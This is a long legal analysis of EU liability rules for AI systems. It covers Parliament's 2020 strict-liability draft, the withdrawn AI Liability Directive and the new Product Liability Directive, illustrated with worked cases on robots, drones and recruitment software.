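Article 5(2) reduces each person's payment in proportion if the combined compensation for several people exceeds the maximum, which is €2 million for injuries. If a cargo drone on the high-risk list fell on a café terrace and injured four people, and their medical costs and lost earnings came to €3.2 million in total, each would receive 2 ÷ 3.2, or 62.5%, of their loss.

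| Injured person | Loss | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architect | €1,600,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Student | €960,000 | €600,000 |
| Waiter | €480,000 | €300,000 |
| Retired teacher | €160,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | €3,200,000 | €2,000,000 |

Property damage has a separate maximum of €1 million. If the drone also starts a fire that causes €900,000 of damage to one shop and €350,000 to another, the owners each receive 80% of their losses, or €720,000 and €280,000 respectively.

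Parliament may not have intended this result. In Voss's draft, the maximum was a "total amount" for all victims of one operation, €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property. Under those limits, everyone on the terrace would have received full compensation. Parliament lowered the figures and reworded the first paragraph of article 5 to refer to "an affected person". A recital also justifies the low maximum by referring to the harm to a single person. If each victim can claim up to €2 million, all four receive full compensation. But Parliament kept the second paragraph, with its "maximum total amounts" and its proportional cut, which makes sense only if the maximum applies to all victims together. This looks like an unfinished edit, and the two readings differ by €1.2 million in the example.

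The maximum also affects what victims have to prove. To recover the remaining €600,000, the architect would have to claim against the manufacturer and prove that a defect in the drone caused the crash, which would take the same expert evidence as if the regulation did not exist. Strict liability with a low maximum therefore spares people with moderate losses from investigating the machine, but not those with the worst injuries. Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases far above the maximum, and such a fund might help her if her government had created one.

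The draft could even have left some victims worse off. Under article 4(5), the regulation would have prevailed over national regimes that classified a system differently for strict liability. If driverless cars had been on the list, maximum compensation for death and injury in Germany might have fallen from €10 million to €2 million.

### What the victim no longer has to explain

If the street-cleaning robot is on the list, the baby's family has to prove only the injury and that the robot's operation caused it. The threshold, the patterned banner, the supplier's test reports and the employee in the control centre don't matter. Under article 4(3), the operator cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful or that the robot acted autonomously. Even a forgotten pram brake would not reduce the baby's compensation, at least on a literal reading of article 10, because only the conduct of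 the victim and of people for whom the victim is responsible counts, and a baby is not responsible for the person minding it.

One of the Expert Group's examples shows how much this simplifies a case. A retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and nobody can tell which of six possible causes was decisive. The probabilities here are invented.

| Possible cause | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The retailer failed to install an update | 35% |
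| An employee overloaded the robot | 25% |
| The robot was defective from the start | 15% |
| A hacker manipulated it | 10% |
| Teenagers jumped on it | 10% |
| A roof tile fell | 5% |

Under fault liability, the victim could not show that any single explanation is more likely than not. The retailer's two possible failures have a combined probability of 60%, which would still not satisfy a court that requires near certainty. The Expert Group suggested that in such a case the burden of proof could shift to the retailer, because the causes within its control are much more likely than the others. The retailer would then have to prove that neither failure caused the accident.

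Under strict liability, the pedestrian doesn't have to prove which of the first five causes was responsible, since in each of them the robot hurt him while the retailer was running it. The retailer might argue that the interference by the hacker or the teenagers was force majeure, but interference with a robot in a busy street is hardly extraordinary. The claim would clearly fail only if the roof tile hit him, and a photograph of his injury or a witness might settle whether it did.

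Causation can still be hard to prove if the machine never touches the victim. A cyclist who falls while avoiding a delivery robot has to show that it moved into her path. She needs a record of both their positions, but not an explanation of why the software steered it there. Strict liability helps much less in the case of the child who developed a psychological disorder after months with a classroom robot, because the family would still need a doctor to show that the robot caused the disorder.

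The operator may use the machine's data to show that the victim was partly to blame. If the robot's camera shows the cyclist looking at her phone and a court puts 40% of the blame on her, her compensation for a loss of €50,000 falls to €30,000. Voss gave this right only to the deployer, but Parliament added in article 10(2) that the victim may use the data too, subject to data-protection law.

But permission to use the data is of little value to a victim who cannot get them. The operator holds the recording and can produce it if it shows the phone, or withhold it if it shows the robot swerving. The manufacturer's duty to provide information is in the chapter on unlisted systems, so it may not help her either. She has 30 years to sue for her injury, but no article requires anyone to keep the recording. The Expert Group's presumption would have dealt with both problems, and Parliament should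 have included it.

### When the operator passes the bill on

Once an operator has paid the victim in full, article 12 lets it recover money from others. Other operators owe shares based on their degree of control over the risk. If the cleaning company pays €90,000 and the court attributes two thirds of the control to the software supplier as backend operator, the company gets €60,000 back. To set those shares, the court needs contracts, update records and evidence of who could change the threshold, but it does not need to understand the neural network.

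A claim against the manufacturer is harder, because the company has to use the old Product Liability Directive and prove a defect and causation. The replay with the old threshold, which the family no longer needs, becomes relevant here, as does the manufacturer's answer that the defect arrived with a later update. The Expert Group expected that courts would often find out who really caused the harm only at the recourse stage, "if ever".

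The operator can investigate much more easily than the family because it has the robot and its logs, and can negotiate access to technical documents when it buys the fleet. It also sees many accidents. No insurer will pay an expert €30,000 to investigate a single claim of €3,000. But if 40 similar claims have cost it €120,000, an expert is worth paying for, and the result may lead the manufacturer to fix the whole fleet.

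A rare flaw, however, may never produce enough claims to justify an investigation. The operator's insurer then pays, and the manufacturer has little reason to fix the flaw. Victims are better off than under fault liability, but their lawsuits won't reveal how the machine failed.

The Expert Group proposed a way to reduce the need for inspection even at this stage. If the makers of the hardware, the software and a cloud service work together under contract, an outsider who has paid the victim could recover their combined share from any one of them. If that share were 60% of €90,000, the cleaning company could claim €54,000 from the hardware maker without proving which of the three had failed. The three would have to divide the cost among themselves, and could agree how before any accident. Parliament did not include this in its draft.

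### Cost, insurance and the list

Strict liability can make a safer machine more expensive to run. If human-driven street sweepers injure ten people a year, each with a loss of €20,000, and the drivers were careless in four cases, a city under fault liability pays €80,000. If robots injure only five people but the city must compensate them all, it pays €100,000. The city might keep the more dangerous sweepers to save €20,000. But the human drivers' other six victims bear €120,000 themselves, so total losses are €200,000 with human drivers and €100,000 with robots. The best answer is strict liability for both kinds of sweeper, which would fit the Expert Group's principle that comparable risks should have similar liability rules.

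The experts also considered the worry that strict liability discourages research. They replied that uncertainty about who is liable discourages it even more, while a statute defines the risk and helps make it insurable. This argument is persuasive for a company that cannot estimate its exposure, but less so for one that now expects to win most claims because nobody can prove fault.

Insurers struggle to calculate premiums for new machines because the machines have no accident history. The Expert Group warned that compulsory insurance could keep a technology off the market if no insurer would cover it. A maximum helps, because an insurer can set a price if it can lose at most €3 million per accident. This is the best argument for reading Parliament's €2 million limit as a total for all injured people, even if the result is harsh for the architect.

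Voss trusted insurers to develop suitable policies, but Parliament expected the market alone to produce uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better products. It also hoped that data logged by the machines would help insurers estimate risks, which wouldn't require anyone to explain a particular accident.

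The list of systems may be the hardest part. Voss's draft named five kinds: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. The last item would have settled the pram case. The draft gave assistance as the sector for autonomous robots, so that item might also have included the care robot in the hallway. The 82-year-old man benefits from the robot and has some control over it, so he might have counted as its operator and needed insurance. The list is blank in the adopted version. *Regulating high-risk AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, mentions that only the early drafts named specific systems.

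Parliament wanted the Commission to review the list at least every six months, with each change taking effect six months after its adoption. A new kind of robot could therefore work in public for about a year before strict liability applied. Paragraph 21 of Parliament's resolution proposed applying strict liability to unlisted systems that caused repeated serious incidents. If such a system was later listed, the listing would take effect from the first proven incident. But the articles of the draft regulation don't include this exception. An operator that only later learns it was strictly liable may also have no insurance.

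Bertolini and Episcopo argue in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the distinction between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. A general rule for dangerous activities would remove the need for a list of high-risk systems, but the Expert Group found that courts in countries with such rules interpret them quite differently. A completed list seems preferable, because a pedestrian's lawyer can read it before deciding whether to hire an expert. Bertolini and Episcopo also object that the experts relied mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing who is liable. That objection is fair for machines outside the strict-liability rule, where a victim depends on presumptions and on what a log contains.

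The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, nevertheless focused on evidence and did not make operators strictly liable. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), it would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Expert Group had suggested a similar rule for withheld logs. The Commission scrapped the proposal in 2025, the same year Bertolini's study for Parliament argued for a return to strict liability.

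## The AI Liability Directive, 2022 to 2025: presuming the link that cannot be seen

The European Commission answered Parliament's 2020 draft on 28 September 2022 with a much narrower one. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the AI Liability Directive, left each country's fault rules in place and changed only how a claimant could prove a claim under them.

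The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics who answered its consultation strongly supported that, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission left the question to a review due five years after the deadline for national laws, or seven years after the directive would take effect, arguing that the AI products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely on the market. It also rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, because that might discourage innovation, and chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool".

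The proposed directive addressed a narrow problem. When a person's carelessness may have caused harm through an AI system, the claimant has to show that the carelessness changed what the system did. In the pram case, for example, the claimant would have to show that poor training data had lowered the pram's score. The Commission wanted courts to presume links of this kind.

### A rejected applicant asks for evidence

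Suppose an accountant aged 54 applies for a job at a logistics company. Software bought from a supplier gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and rejects everything below 60. Hers scores 52, and the rejection arrives eleven minutes after she applied. She suspects that the software marks down older people. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Recruitment software is on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so article 3 of the proposal would have applied. Under that article, the claimant first asks the employer and the supplier for the evidence they hold. If they refuse, she can ask a court to order disclosure, even before she sues anyone. She has to present facts that make her claim plausible, and the court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order the companies to preserve the evidence, which Parliament's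 2020 draft did not require anyone to do.

It is unclear how much evidence she needs for a "plausible" claim. The eleven minutes suggest that no human read her application, but they don't suggest age discrimination. It would help if a 31-year-old former colleague with the same qualifications got an interview. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, point out that a rejected applicant may have no reason to suspect bias in the first place. They are writing about rights to an explanation, but the problem applies equally to a disclosure order, because a person who suspects nothing won't ask for one.

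If the court orders the supplier to hand over its tests on older applicants and the supplier does not comply, article 3(5) requires the court to presume the breach of the duty of care that the tests were meant to prove. The supplier can still rebut this. The rule resembles the Expert Group's rule on missing logs, but it has more gaps. A refusal before the court order does not trigger the presumption. Defying an order made before she sues apparently does not trigger it either, because the presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim for damages. If she sues only the employer and the supplier ignores the order, the presumption does not help her against the employer, so her lawyer should sue both.

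The order also covers only evidence that a company has "at its disposal". If the supplier never tested its software on older applicants, it has no such results to disclose. The lack of testing may be good evidence of carelessness. But nobody would have had to run a new test for her or write an explanation of her score.

### What she would still have had to prove

Suppose the supplier complies, and the documents show that it trained the software on 2,000 past hires, of whom only 40 were over 50, and never checked the data for bias.

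Article 4(1) would have required the court to presume a causal link between this fault and her score if three conditions were met. First, she had to prove the fault, unless the court had already presumed it under article 3. Second, it had to be reasonably likely that the fault influenced the score. Third, she had to prove that the score gave rise to her damage.

| Link in the chain | Who has to prove it |
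| --- | --- |
| The supplier breached its duties on training data | The applicant, unless the supplier defied a court order |
| The poor data lowered her score | Nobody, if it is reasonably likely; the supplier may disprove it |
| The low score caused her rejection and her loss | The applicant |

A breach would count as fault for this purpose only if the duty breached was directly intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's rules on training data meet this condition because they include checks for bias that could lead to discrimination, but the duty to file documents with an authority does not.

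The claimant's case against the supplier of a high-risk system could rest only on a breach of certain AI Act requirements, which cover data quality, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of known problems. In a case against the employer, she could show that it had ignored the instructions for use, for instance by skipping a required human review, or had fed the software unsuitable data. The Commission updated the text in 2024 to match the final AI Act. That version, published by the Council of the EU (2024), made an employer's failure to monitor the system a separate ground, whatever the instructions said about monitoring.

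The supplier could then try to rebut the presumption, for example by retraining the software on balanced data. If her application now scores 53, the poor data made almost no difference, and she loses. If it scores 66, the supplier has proved her case.

The last link may be the hardest to prove. Say 120 people applied, eight got interviews and one got the job. Without the low score, she would have been one of the eight, and if her chances were no better than average among them, she had about a 12.5% chance of getting the job. A court applying the ordinary standard of proof would not award her the lost salary. She might get compensation for the lost chance, or for the discrimination itself, if her country's law allows it. The Commission deliberately left this to national law.

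The step from output to harm is easier to prove in a physical accident. In the pram case, that step is short and a log can usually prove it. The presumption would have helped most in cases like this, where the only uncertainty is about what happened inside the machine.

### When a person presses the button

The employer has a simple way to make her case harder. It could have a recruiter look at the score and press "reject".

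Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only given information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. This is true if the recruiter reads the application and forms a view, but much less so if the recruiter rejects 110 people in an hour and has never overruled the software. In that case the reason for the rejection is still inside the system, but the applicant cannot rely on the rules meant to deal with that problem.

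The legal scholar Cristina Frattone, in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), thought courts could have closed this gap. In its *Schufa* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice had considered how heavily a decision relies on an automated score. By the same reasoning, an assessment substantially shaped by the software would not count as a human one. This seems the better reading, but the applicant would need evidence of how the recruiter used the software. A record of how often recruiters departed from its recommendations would help her more than any explanation of the model.

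### Opacity as a reason for help, explainability as a way out

Explainability mattered in two places in the proposal, and in both the claimant would have received less help if the system were easier to understand.

For systems that are not high-risk, article 4(5) allowed the presumption only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. Recital 28 listed autonomy and opacity as possible reasons for this difficulty. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured him, he would not have to explain how the chatbot works or why that makes causation hard to prove. But he couldn't get a disclosure order under article 3, which covered only high-risk systems, so he would have to prove the shop's carelessness by other means before the presumption could apply.

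For high-risk systems, the presumption was the normal rule, but under article 4(4) the court could not apply it if the defendant showed that "sufficient evidence and expertise is reasonably accessible" for the claimant to prove the link herself. Recital 27 mentioned the documents and logs required by the AI Act as a possible source of this evidence. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to disclose evidence and make their systems transparent.

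Whether the directive would have rewarded explainable systems depends on what the evidence shows. Suppose the accountant's supplier could have used either a neural network or a table that adds or deducts points for each item in an application, and that it trains both on the same poor data. In one version of the facts, the bad data lowered her score by 14 points, and she would otherwise have passed with 66. In the other, it lowered her score by three points, and she would have failed anyway with 55.

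| | Readable points table | Opaque neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor data cost her 14 points | She can prove it from the table | The court presumes it |
| Poor data cost her 3 points | The supplier is cleared | The supplier may lose because it cannot show this |

A supplier whose carelessness caused the damage is liable whether or not its system is readable. A readable system helps a supplier that was careless but whose carelessness did not cause the damage, because the supplier can use it to show this. This is sensible because it gives companies a reason to keep good evidence without letting them escape liability through opacity.

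The weak point is the word "accessible", because the text did not mention cost. An expert may find the points table easy to analyse, but if the expert charges €10,000 and the claim is worth €8,000, the applicant can't use the table. A court could hold that expertise she cannot afford is not reasonably accessible. If courts ignored cost, however, a supplier could avoid the presumption by sending her thousands of pages of documentation, leaving her worse off than if it had sold an opaque system. Bertolini lists "information overflow" among the risks of the disclosure rules.

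Chung and colleagues expected the incentive to be so strong that explainability would in effect become compulsory. They advised companies that use high-risk systems to avoid black-box models and publish enough material to explain the system's behaviour. They also worried that companies would spend heavily on explainability even if the systems became no more accurate or safe. They overstated the effect of article 4, because the presumption would have arisen only after the claimant had established fault. A supplier that had met its duties under the AI Act would have had little to fear from an opaque model.

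They were right, though, that a short explanation written for consumers would not defeat the presumption. They wrote that a company would probably have to publish data sets and methods showing exactly how the alleged fault did or did not cause the damage to do so.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the claimant's side. Explanations of algorithms rarely demonstrate a precise causal link to a specific harm, so they would seldom decide a case alone. But the proposal lowered what the claimant had to show, so weaker evidence could count. A feature-attribution report that lists the applicant's graduation year among the main reasons for her low score may not prove that the poor training data caused her rejection, but it could still show that an influence was "reasonably likely", which is all that the second condition required.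 The same report would not free the supplier from the presumption, since article 4(4) demanded evidence sufficient to prove the link, so an unreliable explanation would have helped the applicant more than the supplier.

According to the paper, it is also doubtful that an expert could call a developer careless for not using explanation methods. There are no widely accepted practices for using them, and the developer could reply that the methods are too inconsistent to rely on.

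### Proof of compliance instead of an explanation

In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, the legal scholar Grozdanovski argues that the Commission chose the wrong kind of evidence. Its rules would mainly show whether a company had complied with technical standards. He argues that litigants also need post-hoc explanations, which show how the system works and why it produced the harmful output. He studied early court cases on AI, mostly from North America, and found that experts wanted to know how a system worked, while litigants wanted to know why it should be considered accurate. He remarks that only the EU legislature saw compliance as what people needed to understand. He bases the need for post-hoc explanations on the right to a fair trial, which requires that both sides can understand and contest the evidence.

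Binkyte and colleagues, who include Grozdanovski, make the point about disclosure in particular, arguing that article 3 did not extend to source code, audit logs or the chance to reverse-engineer a system. The article's wording is broader because it refers to any relevant evidence about the system, and a log is surely relevant. But recital 20's only example is the records needed to prove a breach of the AI Act, and a cautious judge might have limited disclosure to those.

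In the Commission's defence, a presumption is meant to let a claimant win without an explanation. If the accountant wants compensation, a rule that makes the supplier explain the score helps her more than a right to an explanation that she must interpret and pay an expert to check. Grozdanovski's objection is stronger when applied to the defendant, whose rights he thinks the Commission neglected. An employer that bought the software may be no more able than the accountant to explain the score, yet it would have to disprove the link.

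It also applies when the supplier has complied with every rule and the software discriminates anyway. The supplier checked its data, tested the system and documented both, but the model still learned to give lower scores to people who finished university before 2000. Without a breach, she can't use the presumption against the supplier and needs direct evidence of discrimination.

Binkyte and colleagues propose two tests for this, both forms of the "but for" test. One changes a protected characteristic, such as age, and checks whether the result changes. The other examines whether the result would have been different if nobody had used the algorithm. Both use a quantity called the total effect:

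TE = P(y | do(A = a₁)) − P(y | do(A = a₀))

Here y is an invitation to an interview and A is the applicant's age group, with a₁ for older and a₀ for younger. "Do" means that the analyst sets the age group and leaves unchanged everything that age does not affect. Simply comparing older and younger applicants could mislead, because the two groups may apply for different jobs.

Suppose that before the company bought the software, its recruiters would have invited 20% of applicants if all were young and 16% if all were old, so the total effect of age was −4 percentage points. With the software, the figures are 18% and 9%. The total effect is now −9 points, so the software has added five points to the disadvantage of being old.

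This is useful evidence about the software, and nobody has to examine the model's internal workings to get it, but it is weak evidence about any one applicant. Of every 100 older applicants, the software rejects 91, and about nine of those would have got an interview if they had been younger (assuming that being older never helped anyone). Without further information, the probability that this accountant was rejected because of her age is about 10%, which is too low to satisfy even an Irish court.

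She needs someone to rerun her own application with later birth and graduation dates. If the score rises from 52 to 66, she has the proof. Under article 3 she could have asked for existing records, but a court probably could not have ordered this test. A right to have a disputed application rerun would have met much of Grozdanovski's objection at low cost.

The total effect also depends on past data and on assumptions about what causes what. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in those assumptions can change the result considerably, and they have tried their measure only on synthetic data.

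### Bertolini's objection: a presumption that is hard to reach

Bertolini's study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, published on 24 July 2025, contains the most detailed criticism of article 4. It argues that the Commission artificially split causation into two links and assumed that the link from output to harm would be easy to prove.

The study's example is a partly automated car that leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. The software may have failed, or the driver may have switched it off or ignored a warning to take over. If the whole car counts as the AI system, its "output" obviously hit the parked vehicle, and the rule comes close to strict liability. If only the driving software counts, the owner of the parked vehicle must first prove that the software, not the driver, caused the crash. Bertolini calls this circular, because the claimant must prove the hardest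 part of causation before the rule helps.

The objection is sound for accidents in which people and software share control, but a good record can remove much of the difficulty. If the car logged that automated driving was on until the impact, the claimant can prove the disputed point without knowing how the software works. The accountant similarly has to show that the software, not a recruiter, rejected her, and a log could settle that too.

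Article 4(1) of the proposal referred to any duty of care in EU or national law that was meant to prevent the damage, and the recitals gave traffic rules as an example. The proposal limited the relevant duties to a closed list only for suppliers of high-risk systems. Bertolini also reads the proposal as covering only breaches of duties specific to AI, which would exclude a person who broke ordinary traffic rules while using an AI system, but this reading is too narrow.

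The study more convincingly predicts that claimants would often choose other national rules, because the AI Liability Directive would require them to prove fault and part of the causal chain, and would give them only a presumption that the defendant could rebut. Claimants chose other national rules in about 20% of the cases where the old Product Liability Directive could have applied.

Bertolini ranks a strict liability rule for high-risk systems as the best of four options, one that would make most disclosure orders and presumptions unnecessary. A clearer fault rule for the same systems is second. Withdrawing the proposal, which would leave each country to make its own rules, is third. Adopting it unchanged is last, because it would bring the same fragmentation and also hinder a better law.

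Strict liability suits a car or a cleaning robot but not recruitment software, which ranks people for jobs that most of them will not get. Of the 120 applicants, 119 did not get the job. Making the operator pay for every such loss would be absurd, so the law would have to define which rejections are wrongful. That would again require asking why the software rejected someone.

The law professor Philipp Hacker (2022) proposed strict liability only for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as automated vehicles and medical AI. He would apply only rebuttable presumptions to systems that unavoidably harm some people by ranking and rejecting them, such as credit scoring. On this view, the Commission's approach was about right for credit scoring but too weak for automated vehicles.

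### The withdrawal

Parliament's legal affairs committee put Axel Voss, who had written its 2020 draft, in charge of the new proposal too. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the proposal, work stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act and resumed in 2024.

By then the EU was also about to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. LexBlog reported that many member states doubted they needed a second law. The legal affairs committee had asked for an additional impact study, which Hacker wrote. The study, published on 19 September 2024, found the Commission's own assessment incomplete, especially in its brief treatment of the costs and benefits of strict liability. Hacker (2024) recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, combining fault-based with strict liability, and turning the directive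 into a regulation.

The study also answered the member states' doubts. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* mentions discrimination as a risk that product liability does not cover. The accountant, for example, has no injury, damaged property or lost data, so she can claim nothing under the new Product Liability Directive, however defective the software was.

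On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came shortly after an AI summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. Frattone thinks American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. EU countries have rarely agreed on common tort law.

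Parliament was divided. Its committee on the internal market and consumer protection concluded in May 2025 that a directive would be premature and unnecessary, and called on the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. It was fair to call the directive premature, because it relied on AI Act duties that did not yet apply, but it is harder to defend calling it unnecessary, given what the new Product Liability Directive leaves out. Voss had planned to continue, with a draft report in June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

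The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, before that vote took place. Parliament could have challenged the decision in the Court of Justice, but Frattone had predicted that the judges would probably uphold it unless the Commission failed to give adequate reasons. In December 2025 the legal affairs committee decided not to sue. There were calls to revive the proposal in 2026.

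### What national courts can do without it

Courts keep the powers they already had, since the directive never took effect. The European Commission wrote that disclosure orders and rebuttable presumptions already existed in national law. A judge can still accept prima facie evidence, or expect a company to produce records that it controls. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes a scientifically complex vaccine case in which a court granted the claimants a "rather far-reaching presumption of causation". A court could apply a similar presumption in a case involving a neural network.

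Judges can also use the AI Act to decide what a careful company would have done. Once its duties apply to recruitment software, in December 2027, a supplier that never checked its training data for bias will struggle to argue that it was careful. But the applicant has no uniform right to see the documents that would reveal this failure. National courts have differed widely on secrecy. Frattone contrasts a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret with a 2020 ruling in The Hague that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life.

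EU law already gives claimants more help with discrimination at work than the general rules on fault do. Under Directive 2000/78/EC, if a rejected applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume age discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to see the other candidate's file. But it also held that the company's refusal to give her any information could be one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination.

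The accountant can therefore put considerable pressure on the employer, and she may not have to prove how the software works. If the employer can't explain the score, it may be unable to show that age played no part. It will then want the supplier's test results as much as she does, and whether it can get them may depend on its purchase contract.

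## The new Product Liability Directive: software as a product, and what courts may presume

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and, on the same day, a replacement for the old Product Liability Directive. The replacement became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive. It covers defective products of every kind, from glass bottles to surgical robots. The claimant still has to prove damage, defect and causation, but not carelessness. The main changes are that software now counts as a product and that courts must sometimes presume a defect or a causal link.

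The new rules apply to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive stops covering products released on the 9th, so neither would have covered a robot first sold that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. Robots already in use stay under the old rules, except perhaps where a later update changes one so much that the law treats it as a new product.

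### Software, its makers and everyone else

Under recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (September 2024 version), software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Recitals, which give the legislature's reasons, do not bind courts as articles do, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Several of the most important points for AI appear only in the recitals.

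Under the new directive, information is not a product, and neither is source code alone. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that printing a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the customer is injured, its developer will argue that mere information caused the injury. The customer can reply that the chatbot is software and produced the dangerous answer by running. The customer's argument seems better because the directive's recital excludes the content of files such as e-books, which someone has written in advance, but the courts will have to settle the question.

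Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its robot is liable for the software's defects.

| Who can be liable | When |
| --- | --- |
| Manufacturer of the whole product | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component that the manufacturer integrated or approved |
| Maker of a component, such as vision software | The component made the product defective |
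| Importer and authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that stores and ships the product | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative in it |
| Shop or other distributor, and some online platforms | No liable company in the EU can be identified, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
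| Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent and then supplies it or puts it into service | The product is defective, unless the modifier proves that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect |

The table omits ordinary owners and users because the directive does not make them liable. The company that leased out the care robot and the old man who praised it for hurrying to the door therefore owe the injured visitor nothing under the directive. They may still be liable under national rules on fault or strict liability, which the directive does not change.

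*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), an article for small firms in Austria, points out that a business does not become a manufacturer by using software it has bought. It also treats self-made tools as legally safe as long as nobody else receives them. That is doubtful, because Article 4 counts people who develop a product for their own use as manufacturers, and the directive applies from the first use in the course of a commercial activity. A cleaning company that built its own robots would therefore have to compensate the baby in the pram as the robots' manufacturer, even if it had never sold one.

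When several companies are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount, and neither a contract nor national law may limit that liability. Under Parliament's 2020 draft, the architect injured by a falling drone might have received only €1 million of her €1.6 million loss from the operator. Under the new directive, the manufacturer owes her the full €1.6 million if she can establish that the drone was defective and caused her injury.

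### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the family of the child who became ill after months with a classroom robot could bring a claim. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. The visitor's €20,000 violin is covered if she sometimes plays it at home, but not if she uses it only in an orchestra that pays her.

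The Directive removes the old minimum of 500 ECU for property damage, so the owner of a damaged pram can claim for a smaller loss. Victims can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported this change to German app users in December. Someone who can restore lost photographs from a backup for free may have no loss to claim.

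The directive does not cover purely financial loss, nor discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so the rejected job applicant had to claim under other law. Likewise, if a bug in a trading program loses a customer's savings, the customer needs a contract claim or a claim based on fault, even if the program is plainly defective. The directive would apply if the same bug had wiped the customer's family photographs.

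### Products that change after the sale

Under the old directive, courts judged a product as it was on the day of its release. Under article 7 of the new one, they also consider the product's ability to keep learning and, if the manufacturer kept control of it after release, when that control ended. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does.

The manufacturer of the care robot could previously have argued that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned to move at a dangerous speed in the old man's hallway. Recital 32 removes most of that argument, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. The visitor can argue that the robot was defective from the start because nothing stopped it from learning to move that fast. Under Article 11, the manufacturer also cannot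 use the defence that the defect probably arose after release if the defect is in software within its control, and recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms. The visitor therefore does not have to separate what the programmer taught the robot from what the old man taught it. Parliament's 2017 idea of dividing liability in proportion to training would have required that separation.

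The new directive also makes the replay in the pram case safer for the family. Under the old directive, proof that an update had caused the collision also gave the manufacturer a defence. That defence now fails if the manufacturer approved the update or could have supplied updates itself. The family can claim from both companies. If the cleaning company had instead installed its own vision software, and this amounted to a substantial modification, it would be liable as a manufacturer.

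A manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. But under recital 51, it is not liable for the lack of an update that it supplied and the owner failed to install. Suppose the cleaning company ignored a fix that would have let the robot detect the pram. The family would have to show that the robot was already defective without the fix, and the existence of a better version does not prove this by itself. If they succeed, the manufacturer owes the full amount, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce its liability.

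The new directive keeps the development-risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere and not by what the company's own engineers knew. Under recital 52, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered that the defect existed, whereas a neural network's opacity mostly hides why the defect occurs. A supplier that could have found out by testing that its software misses one pram in 50 therefore cannot rely on the defence merely because no scientist can explain the misses.

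Article 11 is less clear about timing. It refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer could read this as a choice. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a manufacturer still sending out updates in 2030 has to keep up with the testing methods of 2030. This second reading fits the rest of the directive better. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

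The directive keeps the old time limits of three and ten years, but extends the ten years to 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. To benefit from this, a victim would have to show that learning had changed the robot in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its initial risk assessment, and that the change made the robot more dangerous. This is one of the few parts of the directive that give a claimant a reason to investigate what the machine has learned.

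### Article 9: disclosure that a judge can follow

A claimant who has sued can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. She must show that her claim is plausible, and the order must be proportionate. These conditions are much like those in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The court can protect trade secrets by blacking out parts of documents or by limiting who may read them or attend a hearing.

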